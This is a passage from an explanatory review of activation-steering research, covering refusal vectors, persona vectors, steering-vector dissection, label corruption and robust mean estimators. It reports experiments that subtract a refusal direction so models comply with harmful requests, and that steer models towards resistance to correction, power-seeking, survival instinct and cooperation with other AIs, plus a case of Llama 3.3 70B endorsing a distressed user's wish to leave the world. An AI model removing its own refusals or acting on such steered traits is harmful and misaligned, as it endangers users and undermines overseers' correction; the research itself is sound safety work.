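The researchers subtracted the vector on two benchmarks of harmful requests to see whether the model would stop refusing. They also added it on three benchmarks of harmless requests to see whether the model would start refusing. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the tested strengths produced the intended change without ruining the text. Steerability is the average success rate over the two directions, excluding prompts where the unsteered model already behaved as intended.

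| Dataset | In Tülu's fine-tuning data? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of Tülu's data | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot | Refusals only | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

These scores overstate what a user could achieve, because they allow a different steering strength for each prompt, which a user could not choose in advance. They are still useful for comparing datasets.

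Bodin and colleagues report that the datasets in Tülu's fine-tuning data steer better than the external ones. On Tülu, the fine-tuning datasets average 0.957 and the external ones 0.891, but most of that gap comes from one weak external dataset, Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the external average rises to 0.945 and the gap shrinks from 0.066 to 0.012. Another external dataset, HH-RLHF, beat two of the three fine-tuning datasets, although its lead over WildJailbreak is small and could be due to chance.

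The control fits even less well with the idea that training on the examples helps. The same three datasets had a larger advantage (0.090) on Llama, which was probably never trained on them. They may be better datasets for extracting a refusal vector.

CoCoNot allows the closest comparison between training examples and similar examples from outside. With compliant examples from outside Tülu's data, the refusals that Tülu trained on gave a score of 0.924, and those left out of its training gave 0.928. When Bodin and colleagues also took the compliant examples from Tülu's data, the score fell to 0.658, lower than for any dataset in the table. The choice of compliant examples evidently mattered much more than whether Tülu had trained on the refusals.

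They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how activations are distributed, the mean difference gives the shortest route across the boundary between refusal and compliance. The proof applies to any dataset that meets those assumptions, so it gives no reason to prefer training data.

Most developers do not publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues tried to identify likely training examples, mainly by looking for responses to which the model assigns high probability. On Tülu, vectors from the 128 top-ranked examples of each kind scored 0.974 to 0.979. Ten random selections averaged 0.966 and ranged from 0.949 to 0.981, so the improvement is slight at best.

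On Llama, the top-ranked examples scored between 0.489 and 0.885, against 0.943 for random selections. In the worst case, the ranking had drawn the refusals and the compliant examples from the source datasets in different proportions. WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the refusals and 74 of the compliant examples, while CoCoNot supplied 41 and 5. The vector therefore reflected differences between the datasets as well as between refusing and complying.

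The random selections, which drew the same total of 256 examples from all the datasets together, beat five of the seven individual datasets on Tülu and six on Llama, on average. Someone who cannot tell in advance which dataset is best can probably do well by simply mixing several, as long as each contributes similar numbers of examples to the positive and negative sets.

Bodin and colleagues also tested Panickssery and colleagues' refusal pairs. On Tülu, the vector computed from activations at the answer letter scored 0.168, slightly below the 0.182 for a random direction. Averaging activations over the answer instead raised the score to 0.459 with the same pairs. On Llama, neither vector clearly beat a random direction.

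The subject matter probably contributed to these low scores. One question is about the model's dream job, and the model "refuses" by explaining that an AI has no career plans. A vector built from such questions may have little to do with refusing harmful requests, even though both datasets use the word "refusal".

### Splitting a vector into its parts

A dataset's name can also hide several kinds of content within the positive set. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, developed a way to find out what a mean-difference vector contains. Their method, steering vector dissection, has four steps:

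1. Record the activation at every token of the positive and negative responses. Pair each positive activation with the negative activation closest to it in direction.
2. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one in each pair.
3. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 directions and writes each difference as a weighted sum of about four of them.
4. Steer the model with each direction separately. A judge model compares the steered and unsteered answers and describes what changed. Other judgements then remove directions that are irrelevant, inconsistent or redundant.

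The pairing is meant to cancel out the token's effect on the activation. An activation for the word "treatment" reflects both the word and its context, so subtracting a similar activation taken from a negative response should leave mostly the difference in context. The choice of pairs matters here because the autoencoder trains on the individual differences.

Nearest-neighbour pairing can also introduce bias, because several positive activations may share one negative partner. In the earlier four-point example, the positive activations (3,1) and (5,3) are both closest in direction to (1,1), so neither is paired with (1,3). The differences are (2,0) and (4,2), which average to (3,1) instead of the true mean difference, (3,0). The second number represents the topic, so the average again includes a difference in topic. Hiramatsu and colleagues search for partners within small batches, which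 limits how often one negative activation can be reused.

They applied the method to two datasets, sampling 8,192 prompt-and-response pairs from each and using two layers of Qwen2.5 7B and of Llama 3.1 8B. The first comparison set answers to medical research questions against general instructions and answers. The "medical" vector turned out to combine several things, which varied with the model and layer:

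- terms from cell biology
- discussion of diseases and their complications
- treatments and procedures
- references to studies and findings
- in one case, frequent use of the word "patients".

Someone who wants a model to discuss medicine might not want it to present everything as a research finding. More examples from the same source would not remove that tendency.

The second comparison used PKU-SafeRLHF responses labeled very unsafe or safe. The resulting "unsafe" vector covered several kinds of harm, but in every model and layer it also contained a component for rejecting requests, for example by calling them illegal or leaving out the details. This component works against the rest of the vector. In three of the four combinations of model and layer, adding the full vector did not make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Removing the rejecting component had a clear effect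 at the earlier layer of both models, but little or none at the later one.

The separated directions usually had more consistent effects than the original mean-difference vector. For the medical data, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a judge model name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 answers, then measured how similar these concepts were. The average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the original vector and 0.33 to 0.46 for the separated directions. The filtering in step 4 explains part of this improvement, since it also made randomly chosen differences look more consistent.

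Only two to seven of the 16 directions passed the filtering, so the method does not give a complete list of what a vector contains. It also takes thousands of examples and many calls to a judge model, which makes it impractical for someone with 100 pairs. A check that needs less data and computation is to steer with the vector on a few dozen unrelated prompts and read the answers for anything besides the intended behaviour.

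## Examples written by language models

A language model can write hundreds of matched texts in minutes, much faster than a person can. Language models wrote the examples in AxBench and the expert and elementary explanations in *VSPO*. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the whole process for character traits such as sycophancy. The user supplies a trait's name and a short description, and the pipeline returns a steering vector, which the researchers call a persona vector.

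### From a description to a vector

Several later papers have adopted the pipeline, including Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, and Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*. It uses three models: a generator that writes the prompts, the model to be steered, and a judge model. The steps are:

1. The generator writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). For "impolite", one prompt tells the model to be harsh, and the other tells it to stay respectful.
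2. The generator writes 40 questions that are likely to bring out the trait without asking for it. Half are for extraction and half for testing.
3. The generator writes instructions for the judge, which will score each response from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100.
4. The model to be steered answers the 20 extraction questions under each prompt. One response per combination gives 100 positive and 100 negative responses.
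5. The judge scores the responses for the trait and for coherence. Wu and Henriksson keep only those that score at least 50 on both. For a negative response, the trait is presumably the opposite one, such as politeness.
6. For each remaining response, average the activations over its tokens at one layer.
7. Subtract the mean of the negative responses from the mean of the positive ones.

The last step computes an ordinary mean difference. In step 6 the system prompt and the question are still in the context, so these activations differ from those of the answer-only texts from which Ye and colleagues got their weakest vectors.

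Both prompts in a pair are used with the same questions, so the topics cancel if the judge discards no responses. In the four-point example, the positive activations are (3,1) for cookery and (5,3) for law, and the negative ones are (1,1) and (1,3). Suppose the model refuses the law question under the positive prompt and the judge discards that response. The vector is then (3,1) − (1,2) = (2,−1), which pushes the model away from law. Discarding the negative response to the law question as well gives (2,0), which does not. Wu and Henriksson's formula averages the two sets separately, so it does not guarantee that they cover the same questions.

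### Steering with persona vectors

Chen and colleagues' vectors could steer traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate, and detect shifts in a model's character after fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues applied the pipeline to the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology, with one vector for each end of each dimension. The table shows the average trait score on the held-out questions for six of the ten vectors.

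| Trait | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The model was already so dependable that its score had almost no room to rise. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak result for "self-interested" to safety training, which discourages the trait. That may be right, but the score for carelessness started even lower and rose to 96.2. The model may also have been only mildly self-interested when told to be, which would have left little of the trait in the positive set to extract.

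These scores are somewhat circular because the same generator wrote the system prompts, the test questions and the judge's instructions. If the generator used a narrow definition of "outgoing", all three would share it and the vector would still score well. Feng and colleagues checked the judge against human raters and other judge models, which helps catch scoring errors but not poorly chosen questions.

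The persona vectors were also tested on PersonalityBench, an outside test with about 90 questions for each of the five dimensions. On Llama 3 8B, they averaged 9.60, almost the same as fine-tuning (9.61) and well above activation addition (8.20). A prompt containing a single adjective scored 8.39, but one containing a trait description written by a language model scored 9.43, so a good prompt provided most of the benefit.

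The vectors can also lower the quality of a model's answers. Wu and Henriksson had three steered models answer school exam questions in science and English, and used GPT-5.2 to mark the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The "humorous" vector lowered Qwen3-4B's average mark by 0.42, and the "evil" vector lowered the average mark of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 0.44. Some answers contained invented evidence or contradicted themselves. On Qwen3-32B, none of the changes was statistically significant.

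On Qwen3-4B, subtracting any of the seven vectors also lowered the marks, including the "hallucinating" vector, whose subtraction should have made the answers more factual. Wu and Henriksson used the middle layer and a strength of 2 throughout, without tuning either for each trait, so a gentler setting might have lowered the marks less.

### The pipeline at scale

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used the pipeline to map the characters a model can take on. They extracted vectors for 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the list of traits and the prompts.

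Each trait had five prompt pairs and 2,400 responses, which is consistent with asking 240 questions under each of the ten prompts. Across all traits, that makes 576,000 responses to generate and score for each model. The questions are far more varied than the original 20, but each trait still has only five prompt pairs, the same weakness as in Bas and Novak's data.

Lu and colleagues kept only traits with at least ten pairs whose two sides scored 50 or more points apart. They describe these as pairs of system prompts, but each trait had only five of those, so they probably mean pairs of responses.

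A required gap is stricter than a fixed threshold. A positive response that scores 55 and a negative one that scores 45 fall on the correct sides of 50 but differ by only 10 points. But requiring only ten pairs with the required gap is lenient. If each trait had 1,200 pairs, a trait could pass even if the prompts made little difference in more than 99% of them. All or nearly all of the 240 traits passed in every model, but because the test is so lenient, this is weak evidence that the vectors are good.

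The same paper also covers 275 roles, such as "gamer", "oracle" and "hive", most of which have no obvious opposite. For each role, the generator wrote only positive prompts, five in total, and each model answered 240 questions under each prompt. The judge sorted each model's 1,200 responses per role into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still calls itself an AI) and no role-play. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and averaged each of the other two separately if it had at least ten responses.

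For contrast, they collected another 1,200 responses in which the model behaved as usual while answering the same questions. Four of the five conditions used neutral system prompts such as "Respond as yourself", and the fifth used none. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation over these responses minus the average of the full role-play vectors. Steering towards its Assistant end reinforces helpful and harmless behaviour, while steering away makes the model more willing to claim to be someone else. Steering too far away produces a mystical, theatrical style.

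### Does the generator matter?

A capable commercial model usually writes the prompts, so Feng and colleagues tested whether a small open-weight model could replace it. They had four generators write the system prompts, extracted a set of vectors from each generator's prompts, and tested the vectors on Llama 3 8B.

| Generator | PersonalityBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.28 |
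| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1B | 8.93 |

Even the smallest generator gave better vectors than activation addition, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on a frontier model. This is true for getting a working vector, but on this benchmark a weaker generator removes the advantage over prompting. The prompt with a model-written description scored 9.43, and only the vectors from Claude's prompts scored higher.

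The choice of generator may matter more for traits that are harder to describe. Many texts about psychology discuss the Big Five, so even a small model can write a reasonable instruction to be outgoing. The test varied only the system prompts, and a small generator might do worse at writing questions that bring out a trait indirectly.

### Whose text the model reads

In the persona pipeline, the generator writes the prompts, but the model to be steered writes the responses. The activations therefore come from the kind of text the model will produce when it is steered. Responses by another model may contain phrases that the steered model would rarely use, and its activations when it processes them may differ from its activations when it writes its own text, a difference that collecting more of these responses would not remove.

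Another model's style distorts a steering vector most when it appears in only the positive or only the negative responses. If Claude writes the positive responses and Llama the negative ones, the vector includes the difference between their styles as well as the behaviour. Most of Claude's style cancels out if it writes both sets.

The two models may also be similar enough that it doesn't matter which one wrote the text. Lu and colleagues ran role-play responses from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B through the base model. The three main directions of variation between roles in the base model had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those in the instruction-tuned model. They also report similarities above 0.99 between individual role vectors from the two models. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each role vector is a plain mean and so probably includes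 the large offset that all texts share.

### Astra's four pairs

In one case, text written by another model gave a better direction than the steered model's own outputs. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small model that often repeats the same lines of reasoning until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

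Takehi and colleagues presented this as a new way of programming a network through its weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argue that it is really activation steering with synthetic data. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used Astra's published logs to reconstruct what it did:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same reasoning, but one of them got stuck in a loop.
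2. It ran all eight through the Qwen model and subtracted the mean activation of the productive texts from that of the looping ones. Scaled to length 1, this gave a direction u.
3. It chose 64 neurons in each of two layers and replaced the fixed vector w that each one adds to the residual stream with w − 6(u·w)u.

Subtracting (u·w)u six times reverses the part of w that points along u and makes it five times as large, because the first subtraction already removes that part. Neurons that used to push the model towards looping therefore push it away from looping. The effect is like adding a multiple of u to the activation, where the multiple depends on how active those neurons are.

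The direction is therefore a mean difference computed from only four pairs. Astra found it in about 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours choosing the neurons and the strength.

Barry then computed a second direction from the Qwen model's own outputs, using a simple repetition detector to label tokens as looping or productive. For each direction, an optimisation procedure selected eight neurons per layer and set how much to change each one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and on IFEval (a test of following instructions).

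| Source of the direction | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's four pairs | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| The model's own outputs | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

Wang, Hsu and colleagues call the synthetic texts "substantially more effective" than real outputs. Barry's results show a smaller advantage of about four percentage points on the two mathematics tests, and none on IFEval. With 500 problems, a four-point gap is only slightly larger than the expected random error. The better result also used some of the model's own outputs, which Barry's procedure needed to set the size of each change.

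If the advantage is real, matching probably explains much of it. Astra's pairs keep the reasoning the same and vary only the repetition. In real outputs, looping tokens tend to come later in the text than productive ones and disproportionately from problems the model failed to solve, so a direction computed from real outputs can reflect these differences too. Looping is also unusually easy to fake by repeating a few lines. A short imitation of sycophancy might not work as well.

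The model's own outputs can be very useful with a different method, fine-tuning. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned a small number of the same model's weights on its correct answers to other mathematics problems, and 50 training examples were enough. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as a version of the edit confined to certain entries of the activations, so that version was also a form of steering.

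Which edit scored higher on MATH-500 depended on the limit on answer length. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's gave 62.2%, so the two seem to fix partly different problems. Syed used gradients and Astra used a mean difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text's source.

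### Refusals and judge errors

The persona pipeline needs a model that can show the trait when told to, and safety training makes this harder for the traits that safety researchers most want to study. If a model refuses to act maliciously in 90 of 100 attempts, the remaining ten responses give a much noisier vector than 100 would. They probably also come from the mildest questions, so the vector may represent rudeness more than malice.

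Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts did not always bring out the intended role. They suggest trying longer conversations, or writing the first words of the response for the model to continue. A more compliant model could also write both the positive and negative responses, although its text would differ somewhat from the steered model's own.

The judge removes many failed attempts, but those it wrongly accepts become label errors. Suppose 60 of 100 positive responses show the trait, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. It keeps 54 good responses and eight bad ones, which reduces the share of wrong labels from 40% to 13%. If the judge's mistakes were random, the eight bad responses would mostly weaken the vector. But if it consistently accepted blunt responses as malicious, the vector would also push the model towards bluntness. Reading a few dozen of the accepted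 responses is a quick way to catch this.

### Instructed and spontaneous behaviour

A filtered set can still consist of behaviour that occurs only under instruction. In Wu and Henriksson's study, one prompt for hallucination is an instruction to make up a plausible answer when the model doesn't know something. Ordinary hallucinations happen without such an instruction and may involve different activations. The vector could represent obeying an instruction to invent things, in which case subtracting it would do little to prevent ordinary hallucinations. Qwen3-4B received lower marks after the "hallucinating" vector was subtracted, which fits this explanation, but general damage from steering would explain the lower marks equally well.

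Running the model on the responses again without the system prompt would remove the instruction from the context, but Ye and colleagues' results for answer-only texts suggest that this could also remove much of the useful signal.

Lu and colleagues' work on long conversations provides better evidence that instructed examples can capture spontaneous behaviour. They tracked the models' activations along the Assistant Axis during conversations with simulated users. Nobody told the models to change character, but the activations often drifted away from the Assistant end when users were distressed or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation while keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis, the model instead recognised the user's distress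 and encouraged contact with other people.

The Assistant Axis was built largely from instructed role-play, but it also applied to harmful behaviour that nobody had requested. A vector for a single trait may not transfer as well. The Assistant Axis averages over many roles, so the quirks of any one set of instructions have little influence on it.

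## Wrong labels and contaminated examples

People and judge models both produce wrong labels. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Swapped labels

Let μ be the true mean difference, and suppose someone has swapped the positive and negative labels in a random fraction ε of the pairs. A correct pair contributes μ on average and a swapped pair contributes −μ, so the expected vector is

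(1 − ε)μ + ε(−μ) = (1 − 2ε)μ

With 30% of pairs swapped, the steering vector keeps 40% of its length and still points in the right direction. At 50% the vector is zero, and above 50% it points in the opposite direction.

Unpaired sets can have different error rates. If a fraction a of the positive set and a fraction b of the negative set is wrong, and the true means are P and Q, the expected vector is

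[(1 − a)P + aQ] − [(1 − b)Q + bP] = (1 − a − b)(P − Q)

If the negative set is clean, a positive set with 40% errors therefore shortens the steering vector no more than 20% errors in each set would.

A higher steering strength α can make up for the vector's lost length. With 30% of labels swapped, multiplying α by 2.5 restores the original average push. It also multiplies the sampling error by 2.5, because swapping labels shrinks the signal but not the scatter around it. In the earlier formula for sampling error, R/(1 − 2ε)² replaces R. The table shows the result for R = 30.

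| Pairs swapped | Length kept | Strength needed | Pairs needed for the same accuracy | Cosine with μ, 100 pairs | Cosine with μ, 800 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | × 1 | × 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 80% | × 1.25 | × 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 60% | × 1.7 | × 2.8 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 40% | × 2.5 | × 6.3 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 20% | × 5 | × 25 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

A set of 100 pairs with 30% swapped is about as useful as 16 clean pairs. Random swaps in multiple-choice tuning data are less of a problem. They shrink the measured effect by the same factor at every steering strength, so on average the same strength still comes out best.

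All this assumes that the errors are unrelated to the content. In the four-point example, suppose a labeller misses the behaviour in the positive cookery text, (3,1), where it is weaker than in the law text, and labels the cookery text negative. Only the law text remains in the positive set, and the vector becomes (5,3) − (1.7,1.7) = (3.3,1.3), which also pushes the model towards law. Swapping the labels of the whole cookery pair would give (1,0), which is short but has no topic component, because both texts in the pair are about cookery.

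### Examples from somewhere else

Contaminated data can also contain pairs that have nothing to do with the behaviour. If these make up a fraction ε of the data and have a mean difference ν of their own, the expected vector is

(1 − ε)μ + εν

Swapped pairs give ν = −μ, and random text gives ν close to zero. The next table shows the result when 30% of the pairs are wrong, assuming that ν has the same length as μ when the wrong pairs show a different behaviour.

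| What replaces 30% of the pairs | Cosine between μ and ν | Length along μ | Cosine of the vector with μ | Cosine of the vector with ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | – | 0.70 | 1.00 | – |
| Swapped pairs | −1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| An opposed behaviour | −0.67 | 0.50 | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| An unrelated behaviour | 0 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| A similar behaviour | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

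Only the examples of another behaviour turn the vector, and a higher steering strength cannot correct that.

### Testing the tolerance

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tests these predictions most directly. The researchers steered Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B towards six behaviours: cooperation with other AI systems, myopic reward, survival instinct, resistance to correction, power-seeking and wealth-seeking. For each behaviour, they used 800 pairs for extraction, corrupting up to 40% of them, and 200 for testing. They ran every experiment three times and measured the average margin between the two answers to a multiple-choice question. They tuned the steering strength on the clean vector and kept it fixed.

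**Random text.** Strings of random characters, matched in length to the real examples, had little effect on steering for most models and behaviours. The steering vector became shorter, but its direction barely changed.

For most behaviours, steering became much weaker once the labels were swapped in more than 20% of the pairs. The vector again shrank far more than it changed direction. Anderson and colleagues point out that retuning the steering strength, which was held fixed, would recover much of the lost effect.

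They contaminated each behaviour's data with examples of each of the other five, which makes 30 combinations per model. This did the most harm, especially when the two behaviours had opposed vectors. The vectors for cooperating with other AIs and for resisting correction, for example, had a cosine similarity of −0.67. Mixing examples of resisting correction into the cooperation data produced a vector that made Llama less cooperative with other AIs and more resistant to correction than the clean vector did. Part of the increase in resistance may be because the contaminated vector suppresses resistance less than the clean one does. On Mistral and OLMo, the same contamination did not increase resistance.

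Contamination with a similar behaviour had smaller and less consistent effects. It sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour, but it still pushed the model towards the similar one.

The vectors for resisting correction and for seeking power were also opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.57. One would expect the two behaviours to go together, so these vectors probably contain more than the behaviours they are named after.

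Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering mostly tolerates corruption of 10 to 20% of the data, whatever its kind. Another experiment, in which they added outliers to the activations to rotate the vector by a chosen angle, helps explain why. The vector usually still worked after moderate rotations, although results varied a lot between runs. In the calculation above, replacing 30% of the pairs with pairs for an opposed behaviour rotates the vector by only 24 degrees.

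The tolerance is probably lower for small datasets. With 20% of pairs swapped, the cosine in the first table is 0.95 for 800 pairs but only 0.74 for 100. Using more than 800 pairs adds little protection. When the researchers used 8,068 extraction examples, results varied less between runs, but corruption did about as much damage. This is expected, because the formula for the average vector does not contain n.

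Contamination can also be hard to notice. The intended behaviour may still respond to steering, and scores on a 100-question test of general knowledge barely changed. To detect it, someone using a public dataset would have to read the examples or test the steered model for unintended behaviours.

### The Lee and Valiant mean

Since the vector is a difference of two means, one remedy is to estimate each mean in a way that limits the influence of bad examples. The method that worked best for steering comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. A practical version by Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, has three steps:

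1. Find a rough centre. Split half of the activations into ten groups, average each group, and take the median of the ten averages separately for each entry.
2. Measure how far every activation lies from this centre. Give the farthest ones a weight of zero, discarding as many as one expects to be wrong.
3. Average the remaining activations from the half not used in step 1.

The original method still includes the discarded activations and those from step 1 in the average, but treats them as if they lay exactly at the centre. To compute a steering vector, one applies the procedure separately to the positive and negative sets and takes the difference between the results.

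Take eight correct activations with a single entry each: 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7. Their mean is 5. Two wrong ones at 0 lower the mean to 4. If the rough centre is 5, the two zeros are the farthest points, and discarding them brings the mean back to 5. (For simplicity, this averages all the points that remain.)

The method restored most of the lost performance. With random text, it matched the clean vector up to 30% corruption. With swapped labels, it came close except at 40%. For opposed behaviours, it reduced the unwanted behaviour and restored the intended one. It changed almost nothing on clean data. With swapped labels, it mainly restored the vector's length, so a higher steering strength would have had much the same effect.

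The robust estimator worked poorly when the two behaviours had similar vectors. Suppose the two wrong activations above are at 4 instead of 0. The ordinary mean is 4.8. The points farthest from 5 are 3 and 7, which are both correct, and discarding them gives 4.75, slightly worse than the ordinary mean. Similarly, when Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking examples into data for wealth-seeking, the robust vector was closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean difference was.

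These successes are experimental and do not follow from the theory. Lee and Valiant designed their estimator for data with occasional extreme values, not for planted examples. Their guarantee also requires about 28 billion data points even at the loosest settings it covers, although they did not try to keep that number low.

### Why most robust means failed

Anderson and colleagues also tried taking a median of group averages, trimming the extreme values of each entry, and quantum entropy scoring, which removes points that lie far out in directions where the data vary unusually widely. All did worse than the Lee and Valiant method, and most gave almost the same results as the ordinary mean. Quantum entropy scoring often removed no points.

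One reason is that steering datasets have few examples for the number of dimensions. Imagine clean data with d entries, each varying independently with a variance of 1. No direction truly varies more than another, but in a sample of n points the largest variance along any direction is about

(1 + √(d/n))²

For d = 4,096 and n = 800, this is 10.6. A method that looks for unusual variation can tell contamination from chance only if the variation from contamination exceeds that level.

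Filtering out suspected bad examples can make the estimated mean worse if the filter's threshold ignores chance variation. In a test with 500 artificial points in 500 dimensions, some of them corrupted, Anderson and Phillips found that the ordinary mean was 2.5 away from the true mean. The standard version of quantum entropy scoring was off by 20.8 because it kept discarding good points. Raising its threshold to allow for chance variation cut the error to 1.0. The higher threshold prevents such failures, but it also lets subtler contamination through.

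Small samples only partly explain why the robust methods did not fully repair the vectors. The problem remained with 8,068 examples, even though the chance level falls to about 2.9 at that size. Anderson and colleagues also attribute it to the distribution of the data, because many of these methods assume that clean points are Gaussian, and activations are not.

However, quantum entropy scoring can work on language-model activations. Anderson and Phillips took activations for the word "field" in sentences about farmland and contaminated them with activations for the same word in sentences about fields of study. The method recovered the clean mean almost exactly when there was a limit on how many points it could discard, though two meanings of a word are probably easier to separate than two answers to the same question.

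No averaging method can make up for missing examples. When Anderson and Phillips removed the most extreme points in one direction, no other method beat the ordinary mean. A judge that discards every example of a certain kind causes similar damage.

Unusual examples are not always wrong. Robertson and colleagues scaled the activation difference from each prompt pair to the same length before averaging, so that no single pair could dominate the average. On Gemma 3 27B, this improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts and never lowered a concept's score by more than one point out of 100. The largest gain was 6.5 points, for a concept where a few differences were about ten times as long as the rest. Dropping prompt pairs that were inconsistent with the others was riskier. For hallucination, it gained 3.2 points on Gemma 2 2B but lost 1.3 on Gemma 3 27B in comparisons at matched settings, apparently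 because the unusual pairs added useful variety.

### Other steering methods

Anderson and colleagues tested only mean-difference vectors. Whether other methods tolerate as much corruption is mostly a matter of reasoning.

Zou and colleagues' principal-component method should be even less affected by swapped pairs, because it already reverses about half the differences at random. Wrong labels matter only in the last step, which sets the component's sign. If 30% of labels are wrong and the examples separate cleanly, a majority vote over five labelled pairs gives the wrong sign 16% of the time, and a vote over 25 pairs does so about 2% of the time.

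Pairs from another behaviour could do much more harm to a principal component, because it depends on the squared lengths of the differences. Suppose 30% of the pairs come from an unrelated behaviour whose differences are twice as long. Ignoring other scatter, the variance is 0.7 along the intended direction and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 along the other, so the component points entirely along the wrong one. The mean difference would still have a cosine of 0.76 with the intended direction. If both behaviours had equally long differences, the component would point entirely along the intended direction.

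*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows a result relevant to linear probes, though it concerns classification rather than steering. With enough data, a classifier that uses the mean difference as its weights gives the same results whether or not some labels have been randomly flipped. Logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, has no such guarantee. In the worst case, even a small share of flipped labels can reduce it to guessing on data that a probe trained on correct labels would separate perfectly. A strong penalty on large weights removes the problem by pulling the weights towards the mean difference.

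Wrong labels are a greater risk when there are more dimensions than examples, because a probe can then usually fit every label, including the wrong ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets with up to half the labels flipped. Probes built on SAE features did no better than ordinary logistic regression. The study measured how well the probes classified clean test examples, not whether their weights could still steer a model.

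A vector computed from a single example has no averaging to reduce the effect of an error. If a fraction ε of pairs is swapped, a vector from one randomly chosen pair points backwards with probability ε, whereas a large dataset with the same error rate would only give a shorter vector. A vector optimised on a single target text will likewise reflect whatever that text contains. No experiment has measured these risks for steering, but they are easy to reduce because a person can check one example far more carefully than 800.

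## Which behaviours each method can be applied to

Checking labels helps only when there are examples to label, and many behaviours have few or none. The table matches seven kinds of behaviour to methods based on the data a person could realistically get.

| Behaviour | Data available | Methods that work | Methods that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has opposite answers to one prompt (taking a small reward now) | Dozens to hundreds of pairs | Mean difference; vector optimised on preferences | First principal component and linear probe are usually weaker |
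| Style with no natural opposite (fantasy) | Positive examples | Mean difference against plain rewrites, other styles or general text | Mean of the positive examples alone, which keeps the offset all texts share |
| Known from one instance (a single harmful reply) | One prompt and one reply | Vector optimised on the reply | Mean difference and probe, which need many examples to average out noise |
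| Known only from a description | A name or a sentence | Persona pipeline; trained generator; dictionary feature | Persona pipeline, if the model refuses to act the behaviour out |
| Comes in degrees (readability) | Ratings | Linear regression; recursive feature machine; mean difference between high and low ratings | Mean difference with a cut-off in the middle, which treats near-identical examples as opposites |
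| Shows only over a long task | A few complete runs | Mean difference at labelled moments, if the behaviour has any | Averages over whole runs, which dilute the behaviour |
| Nobody has noticed it | Ordinary prompts | Unsupervised search, then labelling | Everything that needs examples or a description |

### Opposites, styles and single instances

When one prompt has two opposite answers, any method based on labelled examples can be used. The mean difference is a sensible default because it takes little compute and usually works better than the first principal component and the probe. If it changes multiple-choice answers but not free text, as happened with refusal, the next step is to collect written answers and optimise a vector on the preferred and rejected ones.

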